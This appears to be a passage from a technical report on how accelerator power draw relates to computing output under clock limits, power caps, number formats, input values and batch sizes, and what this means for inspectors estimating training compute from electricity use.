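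A chip also has a minimum voltage. Once the chip reaches it, slowing the clock further no longer lowers the voltage, so dynamic power is proportional to the clock. Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues (2022), in *Going green*, read the voltage of an A100 at different clocks. It stayed constant up to 1,025 MHz, or 72% of the top clock, and then rose in what looked like a quadratic curve. The bend, which they call the ridge point, came at 70% of the top clock on an RTX A4000, a workstation GPU. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, report the same general shape for recent GPUs such as the B200, flat at low clocks and steep near the top.

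*Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* turns this into a formula. Below a transition frequency f_t, power is a straight line with an offset. Above it, power is

P = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)²

where W₀ is the baseline power and a₁ and a₂ are constants fitted to the measurements. On A40, A100, H100 and H200 GPUs the formula typically matched measured power to within 1%. The transition frequency varied with the program as well as the chip, so a curve fitted to one job may not suit another. The same study found that the power of an Intel server processor rose almost in a straight line with its clock. A meter on a whole node therefore adds together parts with differently shaped curves.

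Modern GPUs also have more than one voltage. Liu and colleagues treat the processing cores, the on-chip cache and the main memory as separate domains, each with its own voltage supply and clock. When a B200 slows down to stay within its power limit, it lowers the clock and voltage of the cores and the cache, but the memory clock stays fixed.

### What the best clock looks like

The table shows the invented device at several settings, running work whose speed is proportional to clock speed. One unit of work is what the device does in one second at full speed. At 80% clock and 90% voltage, for example, dynamic power is 320 × 0.8 × 0.9², or about 207 watts, and the floor adds 80 watts, for a total of about 287 watts.

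| Setting (invented device) | Average power | Work per second | Energy per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clock and voltage | 400 W | 1.0 | 400 J |
| 80% clock, 90% voltage | 287 W | 0.8 | 359 J |
| 50% clock, 80% voltage | 182 W | 0.5 | 365 J |
| Full clock, half the time | 240 W | 0.5 | 480 J |

Slowing the clock to 80% of full speed cuts power to 72% of the maximum, so each unit of work takes less energy. Slowing it too far raises the energy per unit again, because the work takes longer and the device draws its fixed power throughout. Suppose the voltage falls steadily with the clock until, at 60% of full speed, it reaches its minimum of 80% of the full-speed voltage. The device then draws 203 watts and uses 338 joules per unit of work, which is the least it can use. At 30% of full speed, it would draw only 141 watts but use 471 joules per unit, more than at full speed.

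The minimum therefore lies between the slowest and fastest clock speeds. *The Energy/Frequency Convexity Rule* (2014) found the same U-shaped curve in mobile processors. Including the power of the rest of the system raises the best clock speed, because finishing sooner then saves more energy. If the invented device also had to carry 150 watts of server overhead, its best clock speed would rise from 60% to about 88%. Running at full speed and then idling, which some engineers recommend as "racing to halt", makes sense only if the best clock speed is higher than the chip can reach, according to *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of the Energy/Frequency Convexity Rule for Nanometer-scale Application Processors* (2015).

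With the quadratic formula, setting the derivative of energy per operation to zero gives a best clock of √(f_t² + W₀/a₂), so a higher baseline W₀ raises the best clock and a steeper curve (larger a₂) lowers it. The paper uses the shorter approximation √(W₀/a₂), which omits the transition frequency f_t. When the baseline is small, this approximation puts the best clock below f_t, which the paper rules out. In practice, the ridge point seems to be a fair guide to the best clock. When Schoonhoven and colleagues fitted their own power model to the A100, it predicted a best clock of 985 MHz, close to the observed bend at 1,025 MHz.

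The same throughput can require different amounts of power, which makes an inspector's estimate harder. The hypothetical device does half its maximum work at 182 watts if it slows its clock, and at 240 watts if it works in bursts. It also draws about 242 watts at a steady 70% clock, so a monthly average of around 240 watts fits either 50% or 70% of its full output. An inspector who assumed 400 joules per unit of work in every operating mode would overestimate the work by 20% if the operator used bursts, and underestimate it by 15% if the operator ran the device at 60% clock.

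Operators can have honest reasons to slow the clock, such as saving on electricity, or to keep it fast, such as meeting a deadline.

### Work that waits for memory

The discussion so far applies to compute-bound work, where the arithmetic circuits are the bottleneck and a faster clock means more arithmetic. In memory-bound work, the bottleneck is the supply of data, so a faster clock only makes the arithmetic circuits spend more cycles waiting.

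A job's type depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. For example, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, stored as 16-bit values, fills 2 megabytes. Multiplying it by a single list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications and about a million additions. The chip has to read the whole table to do this, so it does about one operation per byte. Multiplying the table by 1,000 lists at once takes about 2 billion operations. If the chip reuses the data well, it still reads the table only once, and the lists and results add 4 megabytes, so the intensity rises to about 333 operations per byte.

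A chip's balance point is its peak throughput divided by its memory speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts it at about 206 operations per byte for the H200, which can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 4.8 trillion bytes each second. At one operation per byte, the memory supplies enough data for only 4.8 trillion operations per second, about 0.5% of the peak. With 1,000 lists, the arithmetic circuits become the bottleneck.

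If the table holds a language model's parameters, the single list is like the token phase for one user. The 1,000 lists are like the prompt phase, when the chip processes many tokens together. Serving many users at once also lets the chip use each parameter several times per reading. This reuse probably explains most of the thirtyfold difference in arithmetic that Luo and colleagues saw at almost the same power.

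In the H200 tests, raising the clock from 1,590 to 1,980 MHz during the token phase increased power by about 9% but barely changed the speed. Memory limited the speed, and the GPU also paused between tasks while the host processor launched the next one. In both cases, the extra clock cycles used energy without producing more tokens.

The balance point falls as the clock slows, because slowing the cores reduces peak arithmetic throughput but leaves memory speed about the same. At half the clock, the H200's balance point would be about 103 operations per byte. A job with an intensity of 150 operations per byte would be memory-bound at full clock and could reach at most 73% of peak throughput. The operator could slow the clock by about a quarter before the job lost any speed. Below that, the job would become compute-bound and slow down with the clock.

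A chip still draws considerable power while it waits for data. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran a memory test called the Schönauer triad, which does two operations for every four 8-byte numbers it moves. An H100 running at full memory speed drew around 350 watts, half its rated power, including about 125 watts for the memory. With so few operations per byte, its memory bandwidth of 2.41 trillion bytes per second allows at most 0.15 trillion operations per second, about 0.2% of the chip's 64-bit peak. An inspector who inferred from the 350 watts that the chip was computing at half its peak speed would overestimate its speed by a factor of more than 200.

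Even compute-bound work uses some energy to move data. Liu and colleagues estimated that data movement took 17.9% of the energy in a large matrix multiplication on a B200, although it ran alongside the arithmetic and didn't slow it.

### "Not proportional" and "not linear"

Uptime Institute, which publishes research on data centres, writes that "GPU performance does not scale linearly with power consumption", and Heim and colleagues use almost the same words. This common claim can refer to two different problems.

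Power is not proportional to output if it rises in a straight line from a value above zero. The invented device behaves this way when it stays at full clock and only its working hours vary. Its average power is then 80 watts plus 320 watts times the fraction of time it is busy, so anyone who knows those two constants can calculate output exactly from average power. The relation stops being linear and becomes a curve when the device changes its clock in the range where the voltage changes too. An inspector then also needs to know the clock. Memory-bound work adds another difficulty, because arithmetic may not follow the clock at all.

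The curve also makes "marginal energy" ambiguous. If the device works for longer, each extra unit of work takes 320 joules of dynamic energy at full voltage, or 205 joules at minimum voltage. But if the device is already near full clock and speeds up slightly, power rises by about 640 watts for each extra unit of work per second, because raising the clock also raises the voltage, which increases the energy needed for all the existing work. Someone who measured the slope by varying the clock near its maximum could therefore get twice the figure of someone who varied the busy time, and would estimate half as much computing from the same energy above the floor.

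Power rises approximately linearly with computing speed when the clock and the kind of work stay fixed. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on an A100 in 10-second windows. Each window began with the same burst of 16-bit matrix multiplication, followed by a varying amount of further multiplication and then idling. Total energy rose almost exactly linearly with the number of added operations (R² above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit), at 0.77 pJ per operation. The figure would have been about 1.16 pJ if they had divided the total energy used during the added work by its operations, without subtracting idle power. They couldn't lock the clock, but it had the same minimum and maximum in every window, and the results showed no sign of a curve.

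A linear estimate can also work tolerably when the clock varies only a little. Liu and colleagues tested a fixed energy per operation on B200 programs running close to the chip's power limit, where the clock stays in a narrow band. The error averaged 5.9% but reached 25% in the worst case. A model with separate fixed energies for data movement and other events had an average error of 2.3%, and adding the measured voltage curves cut that to 0.95%. Those improvements relied on event counts from inside the chip, which an inspector with only a power meter wouldn't have.

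## What happens to speed when the clock or the power limit is lowered?

Operators can slow an accelerator with a clock limit, which holds the clock at or below a chosen frequency, or with a power cap, a limit in watts that the chip enforces by slowing itself down. Several research groups have tried both on real chips. One of these experiments is the basis for Heim and colleagues' claim that power does not scale linearly with performance.

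### The experiment behind the governance claim

The experiment comes from *POLCA*, a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues at Microsoft Azure. They wanted to fit more servers into a data centre by slowing the GPUs whenever power ran short, so they needed to know how much this would slow the models. They ran four open language models, the largest being BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, on servers with eight A100s. They sent a constant stream of requests at clock speeds between 1.1 and 1.4 GHz, which is only the top quarter of the A100's range, since its clock goes down to 0.2 GHz.

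Lowering the clock cut peak power by up to 20% and performance by at most 7%. Larger models tended to lose more performance. When peak power fell by about 13%, BLOOM lost 5% of its performance and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, lost none. BLOOM lost less with short inputs because the GPUs had less compute-bound work in the prompt phase. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the study, added Llama 2. It found that lowering BLOOM's clock by about 100 MHz, or 7%, reduced performance by less than 2%.

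Both versions call the relationship "superlinear", meaning that power falls by a larger percentage than performance when the clock slows. In slides for a talk on the work, Patel and colleagues put the saving at "~2.4x better than linear", or roughly 2.4% of peak power saved for each 1% of performance lost. If the 20% power reduction and the 7% performance loss came from the same run, returning to full clock would raise peak power by 25% and performance by only 7.5%.

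The power figures are for peak power, not average power. A language model's power draw peaks in the prompt phase, which usually lasts less than a second, while the performance figures cover the whole request. Suppose a GPU draws 400 watts during a half-second prompt phase and 250 watts during a 9.5-second token phase, for an average of about 258 watts. A power cap of 320 watts might stretch the prompt phase to 0.6 seconds and leave the token phase unchanged. Peak power would fall by 20%, but average power by only about 1%. A clock limit would also save power in the token phase, but the published percentages don't include that saving.

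Training gave a similar result. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned models on a server with eight A100s because they did not have enough GPUs for full-scale training. For Flan-T5 and GPT-NeoX, a lower clock cut the server's peak power by 22% and performance by 10%. These results support Heim and colleagues' claim, but an inspector converting a month's energy into operations needs to know how average power, rather than peak power, changes with speed.

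### How a power cap differs from a clock limit

A clock limit slows the chip even when it is drawing little power, while a power cap takes effect only when the draw reaches the cap. The chip takes a moment to react, and Patel and colleagues saw power spike above the cap during the prompt phase. In training, the cap lowered the peaks but usually left the drops between steps unchanged, so the power swings became smaller.

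A cap far below a chip's rated power can reduce its average draw only modestly. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test that trained BERT, an early language model, on GPUs capped at 150 watts, 60% of their peak power. Training took 8.5% longer and used 12.5% less energy. Average power, which is energy divided by time, therefore fell by only 19%, although the cap was 40% below the peak. This is probably because the GPUs drew less than their peak for much of the time even without the cap.

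Zhao and colleagues also studied a 60% cap (150 watts) across a supercomputing centre at MIT and reported little effect on job performance. Most jobs there used the GPUs lightly, so the cap would seldom have slowed them. Across 123,204 jobs, the average draw was 70 watts, and three quarters of the jobs averaged less than 95 watts.

If an operator declares a power cap, an inspector learns the approximate maximum power but not the speed. A chip drawing less than its cap is probably running at its normal clock, unless the operator has also set a clock limit. If the chip is drawing exactly its cap, it has probably slowed its clock, but the inspector cannot tell from the power reading by how much. A chip can also exceed its cap. When Ujeniya and colleagues capped an H200 at 200 watts during a memory test, it drew about 250.

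Operators can also change the settings during a job. Someone with access to the driver can do it in a few milliseconds, while a cloud company using the server's management controller may need up to 40 seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 GB200s, a type of Blackwell accelerator. When a power panel there nears its limit, Meta lowers the power cap on every accelerator the panel feeds. Slowing only some of them would hold up the whole training job, because the others would have to wait at the end of each step.

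### Compute-bound work: a gentle curve

The most detailed study of training is *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, by Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026). They trained four open language models on 8, 16 or 32 H200s, with each GPU's power capped at levels from 200 watts to the rated 700. They did 131 runs of about half an hour each, in 25 groups within which only the cap changed.

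Colangelo and colleagues summarise each group with a Power Flexibility Index, the fractional fall in power divided by the fractional fall in speed, averaged over the caps:

PFI = average of (1 − P/P_max) ÷ (1 − T/T_max)

Here P is the GPUs' combined power under a cap and T is their throughput in tokens per second. P_max and T_max are the values at the full 700-watt limit. If speed fell in proportion to power, the index would be 1. A higher index means speed falls by a smaller percentage than power.

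The index was above 1 in every group, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67, and depended partly on the kind of model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The fine-tuning jobs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The last column of the table assumes that each group's average index holds at a 30% power cut.

| Job on H200s | Groups | PFI range | Median PFI | PFI of models held back for testing | Speed lost if power falls by 30% |
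|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, training and fine-tuning | 14 | 1.10–1.52 | 1.27 | 1.18 and 1.31 | about 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, training | 7 | 1.24–1.57 | 1.43 | 1.67 | about 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 4 | 1.79–2.67 | 2.10 | 2.13 | about 14% |

These differences are too large to be noise, since power and speed typically varied by about half a percent when Colangelo and colleagues repeated some configurations. The likely cause is that a power cap slows the H200's cores but leaves its memory clock almost unchanged, so jobs that depend more on memory lose less speed. The index can vary a lot even for a single model. When gpt-oss-20b was fine-tuned, the index was 1.79 with training sequences of 2,048 tokens and 2.67 with sequences of 4,096.

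No single curve fitted the results. Colangelo and colleagues tried a power law, T = kP^α, with separate constants k and α for each job, but it fitted poorly. An inspector would therefore need several measured points for each job, or some way to predict the index.

The effect of cluster size is less clear. Colangelo and colleagues tested six caps on 8 GPUs but at most four on the larger clusters. They avoid comparing the published values across cluster sizes because leaving out two caps typically raised the index by about 11%. However, they also recalculated the 8-GPU results with only the four shared caps, which allows a rough comparison. For training Qwen3-32B, a dense model, the index was 1.42–1.67 on 8 GPUs, 1.47 on 16 and 1.23–1.30 on 32. Larger clusters may therefore lose more speed for the same power cut, but the runs also differed in batch size and sequence length.

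Colangelo and colleagues also tried to predict the index from the chips' own counters. The best predictor was a straight line based on one measure of memory activity. It explained about half of the variation when they left out one job at a time, but only a quarter when they left out a whole category of jobs, and it did about as well on the held-back models. Using all 13 counters fit the original data more closely but predicted left-out jobs worse than guessing the average. Among dense models alone, memory activity had no clear relationship with the index. An inspector with access to these counters could estimate the arithmetic more directly anyway.

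These results also apply only loosely to a monthly electricity bill. Colangelo and colleagues measured only the GPUs, not the whole server, and averaged the top 10% of the power and speed readings in each run to exclude pauses for saving and testing the model. A month of real training would include those pauses.

Large matrix multiplications also gained less speed from each extra watt at higher power caps. Ujeniya and colleagues ran them on H100s and H200s with caps from 200 to 700 watts, using 64-bit numbers. The chips drew the full cap at nearly every setting. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 watts increased speed substantially, but between 500 and 700 watts each extra 100 watts added only about 10%. Raising the cap from 500 to 700 watts therefore increased power by 40% but speed by only about 21%.

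The H100 and H200 have the same rated power and peak arithmetic speed, but the H100 was slightly faster at a given power cap. The H200's faster memory used more of the available power, which left less for its cores. Individual cards differed too, and one H200 consistently drew about 10% more memory power than the others.

Meta used this kind of curve to plan its GB200 data centre. A lower cap slows each accelerator, but it also lets the same electricity supply support more of them. Ardestani and colleagues express the trade-off as

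total throughput = power budget × f(p) ÷ g(p)

where p is the cap, f(p) is the speed of one accelerator under that cap, and g(p) is the power the data centre must set aside for it, including its share of processors, fans and networking. Because speed falls less than power, lowering the cap at first increases total throughput. If the cap is too low, the fixed equipment takes up too much of the budget. Using measurements and simulations, Ardestani and colleagues put the best cap at 80% of the GB200's 1,200-watt maximum, or 960 watts. Meta has applied the same method to AMD GPUs and its own accelerators. An inspector who assumed the maximum power for such a cluster would be starting from a figure 25% too high.

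### Memory-bound work: no loss of speed

In the token phase, a power cap often makes no difference to speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports tests of an H200 running models with about 4 billion parameters under caps from 280 to 700 watts. When the chip served one user and wrote about 1,000 tokens, it drew between 150 and 215 watts under every cap. This was below even the lowest cap, so speed varied by less than 2%. When the chip served 32 users at once, it drew at most 292 watts, and speed still changed by less than 3%.

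Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* that an H100 running Llama models generated tokens at almost the same speed with a 400-watt power cap as without one.

Speed can also stay flat while power falls, which is the harder case for an inspector. In the memory test by Ujeniya and colleagues, an H100 drew about 350 watts without a tight cap but kept its full memory speed when capped at 200. Meta's GB200s behaved similarly over a narrower range. Their memory speed was the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but 15% lower at 800. Their speed on matrix multiplications also barely changed with the cap when the work involved fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte, because such work rarely used the arithmetic circuits fully.

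A clock limit can save energy in the token phase with little loss of speed, even where a power cap does nothing. Limiting the H200 to 780 MHz, about 39% of its top setting, cut the energy per token by 21–32% for outputs of about 1,000 tokens, usually with no more than about 1% loss of speed. Cutting the clock fivefold lowered power by a factor of only about 1.5, because much of the chip's power does not depend on the core clock.

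*GreenLLM* (2025) compares the prompt and token phases on a GPU with a top clock of 1.41 GHz. The prompt phase used the least energy at around 1 GHz, close to the ridge point that Schoonhoven and colleagues found on the A100. In the token phase, energy use began to rise again above about 1.2 GHz.

An inspector who knows that a chip is generating text cannot be sure that a lower power limit would barely affect its speed. With many users and long outputs, the H200's draw approached 700 watts for some models, and a 280-watt cap cut their speed by up to 44%. Software that removed the GPU's pauses between tasks would also raise the draw and bring it closer to the cap.

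### Very low caps: a sudden drop

Luo and colleagues tested power caps from 300 to 600 watts on their server with two RTX PRO 6000 cards. When the model solved mathematics problems one at a time, each card drew about 420 watts if the cap allowed it, so caps of 500 and 600 watts had no effect. A 400-watt cap slightly reduced power without changing speed. At 300 watts, speed fell by a factor of 3.1, and the whole server used 2.5 times as much energy per token.

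The H200 also slowed sharply when training a vision transformer under a very low cap of 200 watts, and its clock fell almost to 345 MHz, the lowest it supports. The H100 performed better under low caps, although the H200 was faster on the same model above 400 watts.

The H200's drop probably comes from its memory, which runs at the same clock under a power cap and drew up to about 220 watts at full speed. If the memory kept drawing 220 watts, a 400-watt cap would leave 180 watts for the rest of the chip and a 300-watt cap would leave 80, so lowering the cap by a quarter would cut the remaining power by more than half. The real effect is somewhat milder, because slower cores fetch less data and the memory then draws less power.

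It is less clear whether this explains the drop that Luo and colleagues saw. They attribute it to the cards lowering their clocks, but the same 300-watt cap did much less harm when the server handled four new requests per second. Energy per token was then slightly lower than with a 400-watt cap, so speed must have fallen by a smaller proportion than power. A general shortage of power for the cores should have slowed both jobs. The 3.1-fold figure comes from one server running one model, so it is evidence that such drops can happen, not that they are typically this large.

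### What the curves do to an estimate

| Hardware and work | Range tested | Change in speed | Shape | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, language-model requests | 1.1–1.4 GHz | up to 7% slower, with up to 20% less peak power | gentle curve | Patel and colleagues |
| H200, language-model training | 200–700 W | falls less than power (PFI 1.10–2.67) | gentle curve | Colangelo and colleagues |
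| H100 and H200, 64-bit matrix multiplication | 200–700 W | about 10% per 100 W above 500 W | gentle curve | Ujeniya and colleagues |
| H100, memory test | 200–700 W | none | flat | Ujeniya and colleagues |
| H200, token phase for one user | 280–700 W | less than 2% | flat | *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* |
| RTX PRO 6000, one request at a time | 300–600 W | none down to 400 W, then 3.1 times slower at 300 W | flat, then a sudden drop | Luo and colleagues |
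| H200, vision transformer | 200–700 W | sharp fall at 200 W | gentle curve, then a sudden drop | Ujeniya and colleagues |

Suppose an inspector calibrates a cluster of H200s at full power, where it would perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The operator then applies a cap that lowers the GPUs' power by 30%. If the inspector assumes that speed is proportional to power, they would estimate 70% of the original figure, or 0.91 × 10^26. But if the cluster is training a mixture-of-experts model with an index of 1.43, its speed would fall by only about 21%, and it would actually perform about 1.03 × 10^26 operations. The estimate would be 11% too low and would wrongly place the model below the 10^26 threshold.

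The same assumption can cause larger errors with memory-bound work. When the H100 in the memory test drops from 350 to 200 watts, an estimate proportional to power falls by 43%, although the chip is doing the same work as before. A cap too high to have any effect changes neither power nor speed, so the estimate's accuracy stays the same.

A sudden drop in speed causes the opposite error, an overestimate of computing. If each RTX PRO 6000 card drew the full 300 watts under the lowest cap, it used 75% of the power it drew at the 400-watt level but ran at only 32% of the speed, so an estimate proportional to power would be about 2.3 times too high. An operator trying to hide computing has no reason to run chips this way, because each operation would take more electricity. It could still happen by accident, such as when a data centre lowers its caps during a power shortage.

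Subtracting idle power reduces the error but does not remove it. Engineers who model data centres for the electricity grid disagree about how power varies with throughput. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) assumes that power rises roughly linearly from idle to full throughput. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) instead uses a quadratic curve, which gets steeper as throughput rises, and applies it only over the measured range. That restriction is sensible because a smooth curve fitted at higher power would miss a sudden drop at lower power.

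When the clock is lowered, a straight line between idle and full power underestimates speed. The hypothetical accelerator from the previous section draws 80 watts at idle, 400 watts at full speed and 287 watts at 80% clock. At 287 watts, the line puts its speed at 65% of the maximum rather than 80%, so an inspector who used it would miss about a fifth of the computing.

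## Why can two jobs that draw the same power do different amounts of computing?

The energy an accelerator uses per operation can vary widely even at the same clock speed. An A100 multiplying 32-bit numbers can draw the same power as one multiplying 16-bit numbers while doing only about a ninth as much arithmetic.

### Sixty versions of one multiplication

Kimpson and colleagues ran 60 versions of the same job on a single A100. Each version repeatedly multiplied two 2,048 by 2,048 tables of numbers for about a second and a half. Each multiplication always takes about 17 billion operations (2 × 2,048³), so dividing the measured energy by the total number of operations gives the energy per operation. This average includes floor power.

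The versions combined five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of input values. The least energy per operation was 0.786 pJ, for multiplying 8-bit integers (int8) that were all zero. The most was 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much, for multiplying 32-bit floating-point numbers (fp32) with bit patterns chosen to use a lot of energy. The clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, so clock speed explains very little of this range.

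To measure the effect of each factor, the researchers compared versions that differed only in that factor and took the median ratio of the highest to the lowest energy per operation. Format changed the energy 13.5-fold, input values 1.88-fold and location 1.04-fold. The product of these ratios, 26.5, is close to the measured 24.8-fold range, so the three effects seem to be nearly independent. An inspector who can establish the format therefore removes most of the uncertainty. Among the versions using 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16), the energy per operation ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

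| Version of the multiplication (A100) | Energy per operation | Operations per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| fp32, most expensive | 19.5 pJ | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| fp16, most expensive | 2.19 pJ | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| fp16, cheapest | 1.10 pJ | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| int8, cheapest | 0.786 pJ | 4.6 × 10^18 |

### Number format

Shorter numbers use less energy because the chip has fewer bits to move and multiply. The A100 also uses different circuits for different formats. It multiplies fp32 numbers on its general-purpose cores, which have a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second. It multiplies int8, fp16, bf16 (another 16-bit format) and tf32 (a less precise relative of fp32) on tensor cores, which are built for multiplying matrices. Their peaks are 8 to 32 times higher, depending on the format. Some of the 13.5-fold difference therefore probably comes from the type of circuit rather than the length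 of the numbers.

Floor power explains little of the difference. If the A100 has a floor of about 75 watts and runs fp32 at its peak speed, floor power accounts for a little under 4 of the 19.5 pJ that each operation uses.

At that peak speed and 19.5 pJ per operation, the chip draws about 380 watts. The same power would support about 174 trillion operations per second in the fp16 version that uses the most energy per operation. An inspector who assumed the wrong format would misjudge the amount of computing by a factor of about nine.

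The effect is smaller in real training, though still large. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, trained a vision transformer on a server with one RTX A6000 and measured the whole server's power with a wattmeter. Switching from fp32 to tf32 increased the number of images processed per joule by 63%, and switching to mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic in 16 bits, increased it by 188%. Each image takes about the same number of operations, so the energy per operation fell by roughly 39% and 65%. The gain is smaller than in the A100 test partly because the server's other parts also use power.

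Sometimes the number format changes without the developer choosing it. PyTorch, the software library most AI researchers use, had tf32 on by default until version 1.12, which turned it off to improve accuracy. In tests by López-Rauhut and colleagues, the earlier versions were about 85% more efficient with default settings. Updating the library alone could therefore have nearly doubled the energy per operation. An inspector using the old energy figure would have concluded that the same training job involved almost twice as many operations as before.

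### Where the data come from

In half of the 60 versions, the A100 kept reusing one pair of tables. At 16 bits per number, a pair takes about 17 megabytes and fits in the chip's 40-megabyte cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. In the other half, the A100 cycled through eight pairs, which together were too large for the cache, so it kept fetching them from main memory. Kimpson and colleagues cite an estimate that accessing main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as accessing on-chip memory. Yet fetching the tables from main memory raised the energy per operation by only about 4%.

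The increase is small because the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. It does 17 billion operations on 17 megabytes of data, or about a thousand operations per byte. In the H100 memory test by Ujeniya and colleagues, the memory drew about 125 watts while moving 2.41 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 52 pJ per byte. Divided among a thousand operations, that is about 0.05 pJ each, or 2–5% of the fp16 figures. The energy per byte comes from a newer chip, but the estimate agrees well with the measured 4%.

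Memory-bound work does fewer operations per byte fetched, so the energy of each fetch is spread over fewer operations. A language model generating text for one user does about one operation per byte, so at 52 pJ per byte, fetching the data would take many times more energy than the arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues therefore expect the data's location to matter much more in other kinds of work. Their 4% figure may be slightly low for fp32 and tf32, because a pair of 32-bit tables nearly fills the cache and some of the data spill into main memory.

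The test also leaves out the energy the chip uses to move data from the cache to its cores, because the chip had to move that data in every version. Liu and colleagues broke down the energy used by a large 8-bit multiplication on a B200. Reading the cache took 8.0% and receiving the data at the cores took 3.0%. Transfers between the two halves of the chip took 3.1%, and main memory took only 3.8%.

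Liu and colleagues then rewrote the software so that the cores reused more of the data they fetched. This cut the total energy for the same multiplication in the same format by about 5.5%. Two developers could therefore use slightly different amounts of energy to train the same model on the same chips because their software libraries differ.

### The values being multiplied

Input values change the activity factor α in the power equation. If a chip multiplies zero by zero repeatedly, the inputs never change and few circuits switch. With random numbers, about half of the input bits flip each time a new number arrives.

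In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) multiplied matrices of a fixed size on an A100 rated at 300 watts, changing only the numbers in them. For each number format, the run time stayed the same to within microseconds, but power varied by up to 38%.

Power fell when the tables contained more zeros, had only a few distinct values, or held numbers with similar bits. Sorting the numbers also reduced power, especially when the chip then multiplied the lowest values in one table by the lowest values in the other. Raising the average value also reduced power for floating-point formats. Changing how widely the values were spread around their average made little difference.

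These effects did not always add together. When the tables were already sorted, replacing numbers with zeros raised power until about 30–40% of the entries were zero, then lowered it. Gregersen and colleagues repeated four of the tests on a V100, an H100 and a Quadro RTX 6000. The V100 and H100 followed the same trends as the A100, while the RTX 6000 showed a weaker effect.

They hypothesized that the cause was bit flips, or perhaps the number of bits set to 1. Power did tend to be lower when the numbers being multiplied had more matching bits or fewer 1s, though there were exceptions. An earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), had also attributed the effect to switching. In its tests of 64-bit multiplication, an A100 drew 159 watts more with random inputs than with fixed ones.

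Kimpson and colleagues' results only partly support the bit-flip explanation. Besides zeros, they tested whole numbers from 0 to 3, random numbers with every other column set to zero, and two kinds of ordinary random numbers. The energy per operation rose in roughly that order, as the explanation predicts. They also tested a checkerboard of 0101… and 1010…, which flips every input bit at each step. Under this explanation, the checkerboard should have used more energy than random numbers, but in fp16 it used about the same. This is possibly because the tensor cores encode numbers differently internally, so flips at the input may not cause flips further in.

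The values being multiplied can also affect speed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that on a B300, a batch of eight separate matrix multiplications took 39% less time when the weights (a model's stored parameters) were all zero than when they were random. The same change cut the time for a single large multiplication by 21%. Filling the weights with one repeated value sped up the batch by 34% but made almost no difference to the single multiplication.

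The chip was probably at its power limit and slowed its clock when the values took more energy to process. If so, the batch with zeros ran 64% more operations per second at the same power. But this was a single run without measurements of power or clock speed, so the cause is uncertain.

Real training jobs probably vary less than these tests. Kimpson and colleagues use random numbers from a bell curve as a stand-in for real weights and data, which puts ordinary training near the high-energy end of the range. Someone who calibrated a chip with zeros would therefore overestimate how much computing it did on a real job. In a separate test, one layer of a real language model, running mostly in int8, took 2.5–3.2 pJ for each added operation, compared with 0.53 pJ for int8 zeros.

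Developers may eventually choose values that use less power on purpose. Gregersen and colleagues point out that the neurons in a layer of a model can be reordered without changing the result, and they plan to study whether sorting the weights this way saves power. If a developer did this to reduce its electricity bill, an inspector's figure for energy per operation would also be too high.

### Batch size

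The batch size is the number of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. Latif and colleagues ran ResNet training twice on the eight-GPU server, going through the same 50,000 small images 200 times in each run, so the two runs needed about the same amount of arithmetic. Training took 1,605 minutes and used 123 kilowatt-hours with batches of 512 images, compared with 315 minutes and 30 kilowatt-hours with batches of 4,096.

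The larger batches made the server about five times as fast but raised its average power by only 24%, from 4.6 to 5.7 kilowatts. The median power rose by more. An inspector who calibrated the server on the large-batch run would overestimate the arithmetic in the small-batch run by a factor of four.

Idle power accounts for some of the wasted energy. At its idle draw of 1.86 kilowatts, the server would have used about 50 kilowatt-hours in 1,605 minutes, but only about 10 in 315 minutes. This accounts for about 40 of the 93 kilowatt-hour difference between the two runs. The rest probably went to hardware that was ready but underused, which would fit the low reading on the busy counter in the small-batch run.

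Once a chip has enough work, larger batches improve efficiency much less. When López-Rauhut and colleagues raised the batch size of their vision transformer from 256 to 512 images, they processed only about 2% more images per joule. Their images were also much larger than the 32-by-32-pixel ones in Latif and colleagues' test, so each one required more computation.

### Waiting and filler work

Accelerators still draw some power during the pauses in training when they exchange results over the network. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power drops by about 80% almost instantly, which would leave a 700-watt chip drawing 140 watts. If the chip spent a fifth of its time waiting, it would average 588 watts, and only about 5% of its energy would be used while waiting. A fast enough meter would show the pauses, so an inspector could allow for them.

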